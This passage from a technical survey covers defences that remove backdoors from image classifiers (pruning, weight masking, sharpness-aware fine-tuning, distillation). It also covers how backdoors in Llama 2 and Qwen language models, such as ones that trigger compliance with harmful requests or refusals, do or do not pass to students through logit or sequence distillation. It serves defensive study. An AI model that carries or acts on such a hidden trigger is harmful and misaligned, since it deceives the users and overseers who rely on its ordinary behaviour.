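min over m in [0, 1] of α · Loss(D; m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of Loss(D; (m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second is high when a small perturbation can still make the masked network misfire. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the ordinary one. The procedure is:

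1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Draw a random δ and ξ for each unit, within the budget.
3. Move each of them by ε in the direction that raises the loss on a batch of clean images, and trim any value that leaves the budget.
4. Adjust the mask values slightly to lower the combined loss, and trim them to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 2,000 times in the main tests.
6. Set mask values below a threshold of 0.2 to 0 and all others to 1.

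The remaining weights are unchanged from the original network. The defender learns only 4,810 numbers, compared with about 11 million weights in the network, so Wu and Wang expect a small clean set to be enough. In networks with BatchNorm, ANP perturbs and masks the BatchNorm γ and β instead.

The last step can undo some of the masking. In the example above, a mask value of 0.32 is just low enough to keep the unit silent on the perturbed clean image, since (0.32 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.36. If no other clean image pushes the value lower, it stays above the threshold, so step 6 resets it to 1 and leaves the unit unchanged. With a threshold of 0.4, step 6 would delete the unit.

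### How well ANP works

The main test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images and six attacks: BadNets, Blended, two versions of the input-aware attack, a clean-label attack and SIG. Wu and Wang repeated each repair five times. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Fall in ASR | Fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 85.24 | 3.53 |
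| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 94.55 | 7.04 |
| Fine-Pruning | 76.33 | 2.00 |
| ANP | 96.44 | 1.47 |

ANP brought the ASR below 1% for every attack except the clean-label one, where it was 3.98%. Fine-tuning with the higher learning rate lowered the ASR nearly as much but reduced accuracy almost five times as much. ANP took about four minutes and Fine-Pruning about 24.

With only 50 clean images, ANP still kept the ASR at or below 5.70%, but clean accuracy fell from about 94% to between 85.66% and 89.54%. The BadNets result for 50 images matches the one for 500 to the second decimal, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.

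To test whether the perturbation matters, Wu and Wang set α to 1, which removes the second term and leaves ordinary mask learning. The ASR of a BadNets model then stayed high throughout, and no mask value came close to zero. When they deleted units in order of mask value, the ASR fell after about 5% of the units were gone, but accuracy began to drop sharply at about the same point, whereas it held up with the perturbation. Ordinary mask learning ranks backdoor units fairly low, but mixes them with units that are important for the clean task.

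A more thorough search for the worst perturbation does not always help. Wu and Wang varied the number of gradient steps in step 3 and tested the result against Blended:

| Gradient steps | ε = 0.1: units deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.4: units deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19 | 93.62 | 233 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 2 | 188 | 13.40 | 93.07 | 239 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
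| 5 | 235 | 1.06 | 92.95 | 281 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90 | 92.72 | 296 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

With the small budget, taking more steps finds more of the backdoor, but with the large one it deletes more units and leaves more of the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a strong search within a large budget makes too many units look suspicious, so the backdoor units no longer stand out. For both budgets, the setting with the highest clean accuracy also has the highest ASR, so a defender who chose by clean accuracy would have picked the setting that was worst at removing the backdoor.

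Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in a network and tuning ANP on that. They found that similar values of α worked against BadNets, Blended and a clean-label attack. However, their settings did not carry over to another laboratory's networks. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that the threshold of 0.2 failed to remove backdoors and raised it to 0.4. Even then, the ASR after ANP averaged 30.12% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. It was 57.38% for Blended and 97.24% for SIG, compared with 0.46% and 0.28% in Wu and Wang's tests.

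Zhu and colleagues used 2,500 clean images, five times as many as Wu and Wang, so a shortage of data cannot explain the gap. The two papers also used slightly different 18-layer networks and different attacks, even where the attacks shared a name. For the Blended attack, Wu and Wang mixed in random noise at 20%, while Zhu and colleagues mixed in a Hello Kitty picture at 10%. In the benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, which covers many more settings, ANP performed about as well as Fine-Pruning, but its ASR varied more.

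### Adversarial weight masking

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that ANP fails under two conditions. With only ten clean images, the perturbed network's mistakes spread fairly evenly over the classes, so the search no longer revealed the backdoor. The same happened in a small network with six convolutional layers, where it was also hard to find a threshold that removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy. Chai and Chen attribute the threshold problem to deleting whole channels, which also removes whatever those channels contribute to the clean task.

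Their method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), makes two main changes to ANP. It learns one mask value per weight instead of one per unit, and it keeps those values as they are. A weight with a mask value of 0.3 shrinks to 30% of its size, and the defender has no threshold to choose. With this change alone, the problem becomes

min over m of α · Loss(D; m ⊙ θ) + β · max over δ of Loss(D; (m + δ) ⊙ θ)

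where θ stands for all the weights and each has its own m and δ.

AWM also moves the perturbation from the weights to the images. The full method looks for a single pattern Δ that causes the most mistakes when added to every clean image, and learns a mask that makes the pattern harmless:

min over m of α · Loss(x; m ⊙ θ) + β · max over Δ of Loss(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ) + λ Σ mᵢ

A limit on the sum of the absolute pixel changes keeps Δ small, and the last term pushes mask values towards zero. The full method therefore no longer perturbs weights, although it derives from ANP.

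Chai and Chen tested each stage separately to measure its contribution. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in per cent, for repairs that used ten images, one per class. The Trojan attack optimises its trigger to excite chosen neurons, and the "invisible" attack uses a trigger that people can hardly see.

| Attack and network | ANP | Mask per weight | With image perturbation | Full AWM |
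|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, ResNet-18 | 50.42 / 35.50 | 61.64 / 17.88 | 75.66 / 7.54 | 74.28 / 8.66 |
| Invisible, ResNet-18 | 67.08 / 76.16 | 60.36 / 12.20 | 66.78 / 15.80 | 76.60 / 10.64 |
| Invisible, small network | 47.08 / 30.15 | 70.82 / 19.17 | 78.34 / 14.73 | 80.32 / 12.52 |

Most of the fall in ASR comes from using the finer mask while still perturbing the weights. Perturbing the images instead mainly restores accuracy, by 6 to 14 points across the six tests with ten images. An ASR near 10% is the best result to expect here, because Chai and Chen expect even a clean ten-class model to assign about a tenth of triggered images to the target class. They count anything below 15% as a success.

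By that standard, AWM removed all five backdoors that Chai and Chen tested on ResNet-18 with ten images, while ANP removed only one. Accuracy fell by 10 to 18 points. Chai and Chen describe this loss as minimal, but a model that drops from 88% to 70% may be of little use to its owner.

Dunnett and colleagues found the opposite, with ANP consistently outperforming AWM in their benchmark. AWM typically preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. The benchmark's smallest clean sets had two images per class, close to the conditions for which Chai and Chen designed AWM. One possible cause is the term λ Σ mᵢ, which grows with the number of weights, so a value of λ that suits one network may be far too large or too small for another.

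### FT-SAM: retraining under perturbation

ANP and AWM can only delete or shrink weights, whereas FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues, retrains them and uses the perturbation to make fine-tuning more effective.

Ordinary fine-tuning often changes the weights too little to remove a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs (passes through the clean set), and the ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights barely moved. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger than for other neurons. The neurons that responded most did tend to have larger weights, much as Li and colleagues later found for magnitude-based pruning.

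Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a general training technique that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change. FT-SAM applies it to the clean set:

min over θ of max over v of Loss(D; θ + v), with √Σ(vᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ

Here v is the perturbation and ρ its budget. The constraint applies to relative changes, as in ANP, but each weight has its own perturbation and all of them share one budget. For each batch of images, the worst v is approximately

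vᵢ = ρ · θᵢ² gᵢ / √Σ(θⱼ gⱼ)²

where g is the gradient of the loss. Take two weights, 1.0 and 0.1, with equal gradients and ρ = 0.5. The formula moves the first by about 0.5 and the second by about 0.005, so most of the budget goes to the large weight.

The defender perturbs the weights only temporarily, computing the gradient at θ + v, where the network performs worse and the gradient is larger, and then using it to update the original θ. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this method produced larger gradients for the neurons most affected by the trigger, and the neurons with the largest weights shrank the most.

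They compared the methods with 5% of the training data as the clean set. Average clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ten attacks | Tiny ImageNet, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.24 / 95.71 | 56.35 / 89.64 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.83 / 38.81 | 55.75 / 41.76 |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.14 / 21.72 | 48.23 / 21.04 |
| ANP | 90.80 / 30.12 | 42.27 / 14.05 |
| FT-SAM | 92.10 / 2.47 | 52.18 / 1.16 |

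On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM removed nearly all the backdoors without lowering average accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it lost about four points of accuracy, less than ANP or Fine-Pruning but more than plain fine-tuning. It also worked on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, where the highest remaining ASR was 4.64%.

Giving larger weights larger perturbations helps, but it is not the main source of the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues used the same absolute budget for all weights, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 4.19%, with accuracy about a point lower. They also tried fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights. At one strength, this cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 1.24% and left accuracy at 89.13%. A penalty ten times weaker left the ASR at 74.13%, and one five times stronger reduced accuracy to 28.44%. Shrinking weights can therefore remove a backdoor without any perturbation, but only if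 the defender chooses the right strength.

FT-SAM can also be used after ANP. Against the Blended attack, ASR was 57.38% after ANP alone, 42.28% after ANP and ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.57% after ANP and FT-SAM. The backdoor in that network evidently depended on more than the units that ANP had deleted.

FT-SAM limits the size of each temporary perturbation, but not how far the weights can move over many updates. Dunnett and colleagues argue that it can therefore overfit when the clean set is small. In their tests, its clean accuracy fell when there were fewer images per class, and its ASR changed significantly when the attacker had poisoned fewer images.

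### Related methods with a different purpose or target

Researchers also perturb weights for reasons unrelated to backdoors. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), an earlier paper that Wu and Wang cite, does so in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The perturbation is meant to help the network resist such alterations in new images too. ANP uses a similar search on a finished network to decide which units to delete. FT-SAM is closer to the earlier use because it also trains the network to tolerate the perturbation, but it uses unaltered images and aims to remove a backdoor.

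Other repair methods have the same min-max form but perturb the images. I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), looks for one pattern Δ that fools the network on as many clean images as possible, and retrains the network to classify those images correctly:

min over θ of max over Δ of Loss(x + Δ; θ), with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. Simply alternating between the two steps gave unstable results, because the search for Δ stops before it reaches the worst pattern. I-BAU therefore adds a term to the gradient that accounts for how Δ would shift as the weights change:

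gradient = ∂Loss/∂θ + (dΔ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂Loss/∂Δ

If the search always found the exact worst pattern, the added term would be zero. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* reports that I-BAU worked against all eleven attacks tested and remained effective with 100 clean images. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, I-BAU reduced average ASR to 5.73% on CIFAR-10 but only to 60.54% on Tiny ImageNet. They suspect that larger images make the search for Δ harder. Dunnett and colleagues found that I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning on ASR, clean accuracy and recovery of the true class.

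SAU, from *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), finds a separate perturbation for each image. Almost any network has ordinary adversarial examples, and training against those may not affect a backdoor. SAU therefore favours perturbations that make the original network and the partly repaired one assign the image to the same wrong class, because a trigger is more likely to do this than an ordinary adversarial perturbation. It then trains the partly repaired network not to assign the perturbed image to that class.

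| Method | What it perturbs | What it changes in the network |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Weights and bias of each unit | Deletes units |
| AWM, full version | Images, one shared pattern | Shrinks individual weights |
| FT-SAM | Individual weights | Retrains the weights |
| I-BAU | Images, one shared pattern | Retrains the weights |
| SAU | Images, one pattern each | Retrains the weights |

Perturbing images requires the defender to assume a maximum size for the trigger and a way to measure it. Perturbing weights avoids that assumption, but the defender has to set a budget for the weight perturbation, and ANP's results can vary considerably with that budget.

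SAU can also stop an attack without restoring the right answer. In one BadNets test in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, it cut the ASR from 99.98% to 0.00%, but the repaired model correctly classified only 6.27% of triggered images, compared with 39.95% of clean ones. This may be partly because SAU's training penalises the suspected wrong class on perturbed images without directly rewarding the correct one.

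Even so, FT-SAM and SAU were the only methods in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark to improve on their group's early baseline, which was plain fine-tuning in both cases. Both had lower and more consistent attack success rates but lost some clean accuracy. Since FT-SAM perturbs weights and SAU perturbs images, the benchmark does not show that either kind of perturbation is better.

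## Distillation: training the model to match a cleaner teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that performs nearly as well. A defender can also use it to repair a backdoored model by making that model the student of a cleaner teacher. But if someone trains a separate student on the backdoored model's outputs, often without knowing about the backdoor, the new student may learn the backdoor too.

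Repair by distillation needs a teacher, but a defender who had a clean one of equal quality would use it instead of repairing the model. Dunnett and colleagues describe the aim as knowledge filtering, in which the student keeps only what serves the ordinary task. The repair methods below differ in where they get a teacher and what the student must match.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, made the teacher out of the backdoored model itself. (They are not the group that developed the pruning method MNP.) Their method, NAD, has four steps:

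1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. The copy becomes the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
2. Take the original backdoored model as the student. Pass each clean image through both networks and compute an activation map at several depths.
3. Normalise the maps and measure how far the student's maps are from the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce this distance and the ordinary classification loss together.

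An activation map shows how active a layer is at each position in the image, whichever channels the activity comes from. The version that worked best adds up squares:

map at a position = Σ over channels (activation at that position)²

Li and colleagues call this an "attention map", but it is unrelated to the attention heads of a transformer. With T for the teacher and S for the student, the full loss is

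classification loss + β · Σ over layers ‖ map_T/‖map_T‖₂ − map_S/‖map_S‖₂ ‖₂

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and β sets how much the maps count.

Suppose that a layer has three channels and only four positions, and that a clean image produces these activations:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, channel A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Student, channel B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
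| Student, channel C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's map | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The student's map has length √12 ≈ 3.46, so it becomes (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) after normalisation. The teacher's map has length 2 and becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The differences are 0.37 at the first position and −0.21 at the other three, so the distance between the normalised maps is √(0.134 + 3 × 0.045) ≈ 0.52.

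If every activation in the student doubled, its map would be (12, 4, 4, 4) and the distance would still be 0.52, because normalisation removes the overall strength and leaves only the distribution over positions. The student can lower the distance by weakening channel B or C at position 1, or by becoming more active at other positions.

### How well NAD worked

Li and colleagues tested NAD on WRN-16-1, a narrow residual network with 16 layers, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. Five of the attacks were on CIFAR-10. The sixth, which uses a faint reflection as its trigger, was on German traffic signs. The figures are clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent:

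| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.65 / 100.00 | 81.22 / 17.18 | 81.17 / 4.77 |
| Trojan | 81.24 / 100.00 | 77.88 / 71.76 | 79.16 / 19.63 |
| Blended | 84.95 / 99.97 | 81.22 / 36.60 | 81.68 / 4.04 |
| Clean-label | 82.43 / 99.21 | 81.73 / 75.08 | 80.34 / 9.18 |
| SIG | 84.36 / 99.91 | 81.28 / 9.18 | 81.95 / 2.52 |
| Reflection | 82.38 / 95.16 | 80.34 / 14.38 | 80.73 / 3.18 |
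| Average | 83.50 / 99.04 | 80.61 / 37.36 | 80.83 / 7.22 |

NAD reduced the ASR much more than fine-tuning did, with about the same loss of accuracy. Fine-Pruning did worse than both, leaving an average ASR of 67.00%. With only 1% of the training data, NAD still left an average ASR of 35.93%.

An attacker can put the BadNets trigger in the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that the trigger shifts the activation map less. In a test of the strongest version of this trigger, the attack success rate was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

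For their main results, Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, an advantage a defender would not have. For practical use, they suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, which requires only the clean set. Setting β too high, at 50,000, made the repaired network lose more than half its accuracy.

### Why matching on clean images should affect triggered ones

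Li and colleagues give two reasons why NAD can change how the model responds to triggered images without ever using one. First, fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and the student benefits from this in addition to its own fine-tuning. Second, the attention map sums all the channels, so a backdoor channel contributes to it even if clean images barely activate that channel, and the loss can act on that channel.

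The argument about channels holds for backdoor channels that are weakly active on clean images, but not for fully dormant ones. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation. In the example above, that is 2 for channel B at position 1 and 0 at the positions where B is silent. Matching the map therefore does not directly change a channel that is silent on every clean image, and neither does ordinary fine-tuning.

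Summing the channels makes a large difference in practice. When the student had to match the teacher's activations channel by channel, the ASR of BadNets stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% when it matched the summed maps. Even fine-tuning without a teacher did better than channel-by-channel matching, at 17.18%. That matching may have kept the student too close to the backdoored model it started from, since the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of that model.

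Li and colleagues repeated the distillation up to five times, but the ASR did not fall any further, and in some cases it rose by about two points. This fits less well with the idea that the effects of the two rounds of fine-tuning add up.

NAD may also weaken the backdoor by heavily damaging the network at first and then rebuilding it on clean images. In one BadNets test, the student's clean accuracy dropped from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch, and its ASR was then 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, accuracy had recovered to 81.55% and the ASR had risen slightly, to 4.21%. This damage cannot be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuning baseline used the same training settings and removed less of the backdoor.

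### When the teacher still has the backdoor

Dunnett and colleagues doubt that NAD can work when fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor, since the teacher is then still backdoored. The results table is partial evidence against this. After fine-tuning, the Trojan and clean-label backdoors still worked on more than 70% of triggered images, and NAD's teachers came from much the same fine-tuning. After NAD, the students' rates were 19.63% and 9.18%, probably far below their teachers' rates.

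The student can become cleaner than its teacher only if it does not imitate the teacher too closely. Li and colleagues found that after about 20 epochs the student overfitted to the partly repaired teacher. They recommend stopping once clean accuracy no longer improves, which happened around the fifth epoch. The teacher also has to be at least partly repaired. When Li and colleagues used the original backdoored model to teach a fine-tuned copy, the attack success rate fell only slightly.

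A defender can avoid the problem by training a teacher from scratch on the clean set. Such a teacher has no backdoor, but its accuracy is low. With 5% of CIFAR-10, five teachers of different depths and widths reached only 61% to 65%. They still reduced the ASR of BadNets to between 2.95% and 4.68%, and the students kept 74.53% to 79.07% accuracy, well above their teachers'. A fine-tuned teacher left the student at 81.17%, so it remained the better choice in these tests. All five teachers were WideResNets, like the student, so the experiment covers different sizes of one architecture.

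### ARGD: matching the relations between layers

NAD compares each of the student's maps with the teacher's map at the same depth. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that this ignores how the maps at different depths relate to one another. Their method, ARGD, treats the maps of a network as the nodes of a graph and connects every pair with an edge:

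edge(i, j) = ‖map_i − map_j‖₂, after resizing both maps to the same shape

The matching loss has three parts. The node loss is the distance NAD uses between teacher and student maps at the same depth. The edge loss is the average of (edge_T(i, j) − edge_S(i, j))² over all pairs of layers, so the student's maps have to change from layer to layer by about as much as the teacher's do. The embedding loss compares each student map with the teacher's maps at every depth, and learned weights set how much each comparison counts.

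Xia and colleagues added the parts one at a time, again on WRN-16-1 with 5% of CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over six attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.66 | 87.53 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.31 | 6.29 |
| With node loss (NAD) | 79.04 | 5.70 |
| With node and edge losses | 79.88 | 3.03 |
| With all three losses (ARGD) | 80.38 | 2.41 |

ARGD improves on NAD consistently, but only slightly in absolute terms. Xia and colleagues report that it lowers the ASR by up to 94.85% relative to NAD. That figure comes from the Blended attack, where the ASR was 2.33% with NAD and 0.12% with ARGD.

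In NAD's own tests, fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37.36%, and distillation appeared to provide most of the protection. In Xia and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning reached 6.29% on the same kind of network with the same share of clean data, and NAD improved on it by only 0.6 points. One reason is that Xia and colleagues gave the fine-tuning baseline ten extra epochs. Their clean-label backdoor was also weak, with an ASR of 45.94% before any defence. But their Trojan backdoor started at 99.81%, and fine-tuning cut it to 3.57%, compared with 71.76% in NAD's tests. The benefit of distillation over fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on how well the experimenters fine-tune.

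With 1% of the training data, NAD's average clean accuracy fell to 64.06%, compared with 76.04% for fine-tuning and 76.57% for ARGD. Its ASR was 6.38%, only slightly below the 7.78% for fine-tuning.

### BCU: the suspect model as its own teacher

NAD and ARGD need labels for the clean images. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement by using the unrepaired backdoored model as the teacher. Its method, BCU, trains the student only on the teacher's predictions for clean images, which should not trigger the backdoor.

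The student starts as a copy of the suspect model with some of its weights replaced by random numbers. Without this step, the student would already match its teacher perfectly, so training would have nothing to correct and the backdoor would remain. On ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues replaced 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, 27% in the last two blocks and 10% in the final classification layer. In total, this was about a fifth of the model's weights.

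The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, which both networks soften with a temperature τ. If z_k is the network's score for class k, then

p_k = exp(z_k/τ) / Σ exp(z_j/τ)

Loss = Σ over classes p_T · log(p_T/p_S)

If the teacher's scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, while a temperature of 4 gives 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The softened probabilities give the student more information about which wrong classes the teacher scores higher.

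With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, BCU lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 97.18% to 3.74%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. NAD, using labels for the same number of images, left an average ASR of 11.26%. Most of the gap came from the clean-label attack, where the ASR was 97.14% after fine-tuning, 52.74% after NAD and 1.81% after BCU. This supports Dunnett and colleagues' concern about NAD's teacher. In BCU, the random weights break the backdoor before training begins, so the method does not depend on successful fine-tuning.

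Pang and colleagues replaced more weights in later layers because they expected this to preserve more of the clean task. Replacing more weights in earlier layers instead reduced accuracy to 86.30%. But replacing the same share in every layer gave 91.39% accuracy and an ASR of 3.87%, almost as good as their scheme.

Since the images need no labels, they do not have to show the classes that the model was trained on. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the results with different images were:

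| Unlabelled images | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.59 | 3.74 | 9.86 (WaNet) |
| German traffic signs | 82.59 | 17.99 | 83.89 (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.06 | 15.32 | 61.75 (Blended) |
| A broader selection from ImageNet, with 1,000 classes | 91.99 | 9.71 | 22.60 (WaNet) |

The defence failed outright in two cases, which the averages don't show. Pang and colleagues suspect that some unrelated images resemble a trigger by chance. The simple shapes of traffic signs might act like WaNet's warping, and pictures from the internet may contain faint noise like that of the Blended trigger. The teacher would then show its backdoor behaviour on those images, and the student would relearn it. Consistent with this, using more images from the two ImageNet collections raised the ASR for Blended, SIG and WaNet, the attacks with the faintest triggers.

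### When a new student learns from a backdoored image classifier

The same reasoning applies when a separate student learns from a backdoored teacher. If the training images never set off the backdoor and the teacher's outputs on them contain no trace of it, the student has nothing to learn it from. Wang and Zhao (2025) suggest in *BackWeak* that ordinary backdoors transfer poorly to students because normal training keeps the backdoor separate from the clean task, so it hardly affects the teacher's outputs on clean images.

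Wang and Zhao report that an attacker can design backdoors to survive distillation. These backdoors slightly change the teacher's outputs on clean images, and they passed to students of various architectures with high attack success rates. The attacker did not need to know which architecture or distillation method the victim would use.

Wang and Zhao also question some earlier reports of backdoors that survive distillation. The triggers in those studies resembled universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause many networks to misclassify most images. Such a pattern can make a student misclassify images even if it inherited no backdoor. An experimenter therefore has to test the trigger on a clean model too to show that the student inherited the backdoor. They call a trigger "weak" if it raises the share of images that a clean model assigns to the target class by no more than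 about ten percentage points.

### When a new student learns from a backdoored language model

A language model generates text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.

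Matching a teacher's logits can expose the student to traces of a backdoor that a single written answer would probably not show. Suppose the backdoor makes the teacher refuse requests, and a harmless prompt resembles the trigger in some way. The teacher might then give a refusal a probability of 3% instead of the usual 0.1%. One written answer will almost certainly be normal, so the student learns nothing about this increase from it, whereas matching logits trains the student on the 3% every time.

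De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested logit distillation with six known backdoors in Llama 2 models. Each backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The teachers' ASRs ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%. After distillation into a clean Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, no student's ASR exceeded 5.7%. In three of the six cases, the trigger made the student no more likely to comply. De Muri and colleagues say this is because the triggers almost never occur in Alpaca, so distillation gives the student no information about them.

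They then built backdoors for an attacker who can guess which public datasets people will use for distillation. These did pass to students, with attack success rates of up to about 60% for harmful requests. Transfer was stronger when the distillation data had more in common with the trigger, but it often worked on datasets the attacker had not anticipated. The main experiments used the best trigger for each dataset, so they show roughly the worst case for the user.

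ASR alone can be misleading here, because distillation may also damage a student's safety training. De Muri and colleagues therefore report a false trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the student shows the target behaviour. They also tested a harmless backdoor that makes the model answer in French. The table gives the students' false trigger rate followed by their ASR, in per cent:

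| Teacher and student | Complying with harmful requests | Answering in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to a smaller Qwen2.5 | 45.3 / 63.3 | 1.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 5.1 / 25.3 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 21.1 / 20.7 | 3.3 / 68.6 |

The Mistral student complied with about a fifth of harmful requests with or without the trigger. It had become less safe, but it had not acquired a working backdoor for harmful requests. The French backdoor, however, transferred to all three students.

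Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared sequence and logit distillation directly. Their Qwen and Gemma teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of requests when a trigger was present. The students learned either from answers to ordinary questions in a public dataset called Dolly or from sequences of numbers. Averaged over four triggers and four students, the refusal rates on triggered prompts were:

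| Training | Triggered refusals |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 2.19 |
| Sequence distillation, numbers | 2.12 |
| Sequence distillation, Dolly | 1.31 |
| Logit distillation, numbers | 9.91 |
| Logit distillation, Dolly | 31.03 |

Sequence distillation did not pass on the backdoor at all. Logit distillation on Dolly did, but the strength varied by trigger. Refusal rates reached 85.5% for a trigger modelled on De Muri and colleagues' method and ranged from 6.5% to 46% for three rare triggers.

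Mansurov and colleagues' figures for rare triggers conflict with De Muri and colleagues' finding that such backdoors hardly transfer, although both groups trained students to match the teacher's logits. One possible reason is that refusal is easier to pass on than compliance with harmful requests, which a student's safety training works against. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers also responded to the trigger almost every time, whereas five of De Muri and colleagues' six teachers did so less than 40% of the time. But the sixth had an ASR of 93.3% and its student only 2.0%, so the strength of the teacher's backdoor cannot fully explain the difference. Most of the results in Mansurov and colleagues' comparison come from a single training run.

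The measured ASR also depends on how refusals are counted. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. When Mansurov and colleagues counted only answers containing that exact sentence, every student's ASR was 0.0%, including that of the student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The students had inherited the refusals but phrased them differently. The other ASR figures above come from a language model that classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of 50 examples.

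### Subliminal learning and the choice of student

Sequence distillation does not reliably filter out hidden properties. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the questions of a science benchmark, GPQA, and had students learn from number sequences that those teachers wrote. The students' GPQA scores rose by 3.17 points on average. Part of this gain did not come from the benchmark, because in a control with one student, number sequences from an ordinary teacher raised the score by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 for the benchmark-trained teacher. The difference was clearer in the same control on a second benchmark, ARC-Challenge, where the score fell by 2.56 points with the ordinary teacher and rose by 6.31 with the benchmark-trained teacher.

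The experiment builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. According to Mansurov and colleagues, a teacher's traits can pass to a student through number sequences with no apparent connection to those traits, even after the data is filtered, but only if both models start from the same base model. A general trait affects the teacher's output in many places, so even unrelated text can carry traces of it. A backdoor, however, affects the output mainly when the trigger is present, which would explain why the number sequences carried knowledge of the benchmark but not the backdoor.

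Someone distilling from an untrusted model could therefore block subliminal learning by choosing a student with a different base model. This does not reliably keep out backdoors if the student matches logits, since the French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral with an ASR of 68.6%. Training on the teacher's text instead of its logits kept out the refusal backdoors even when teacher and student shared a base model, but only in tests where that text did not display the backdoor behaviour.

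## Whether the backdoor is erased or only suppressed

Researchers usually judge the repair methods above by how much they lower the attack success rate (ASR), but part of a backdoor can remain in the weights even when its trigger no longer works.

### Three standards of removal

"Removing" a backdoor can mean at least three things:

- **Disabling the trigger**: the attacker's trigger no longer produces the target class. ASR measures this.
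- **Restoring correct labels**: the model assigns triggered inputs to their true classes. Robust accuracy measures this.
- **Preventing cheap restoration**: nobody can bring the backdoor back with a little extra training or a small change to the trigger. "Cheap" here means cheaper than doing the same to a clean model, since a clean model can learn a backdoor too.

Take a made-up model with ten classes and 90% clean accuracy, and 900 triggered test images from the nine classes that are not the target:

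| The model assigns the image to | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The target class | 882 (98%) | 18 (2%) |
| The true class | 9 (1%) | 342 (38%) |
| Another wrong class | 9 (1%) | 540 (60%) |

The attack success rate has fallen from 98% to 2%, but the model still misclassifies 62% of triggered images, compared with 10% of clean ones. An attacker who wants a car to miss stop signs may not care which wrong label the model assigns. Some of the errors may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a trigger that hides part of an image can also cause a clean model to make errors. The 62% should therefore be compared with a clean model's error rate on the same triggered images.

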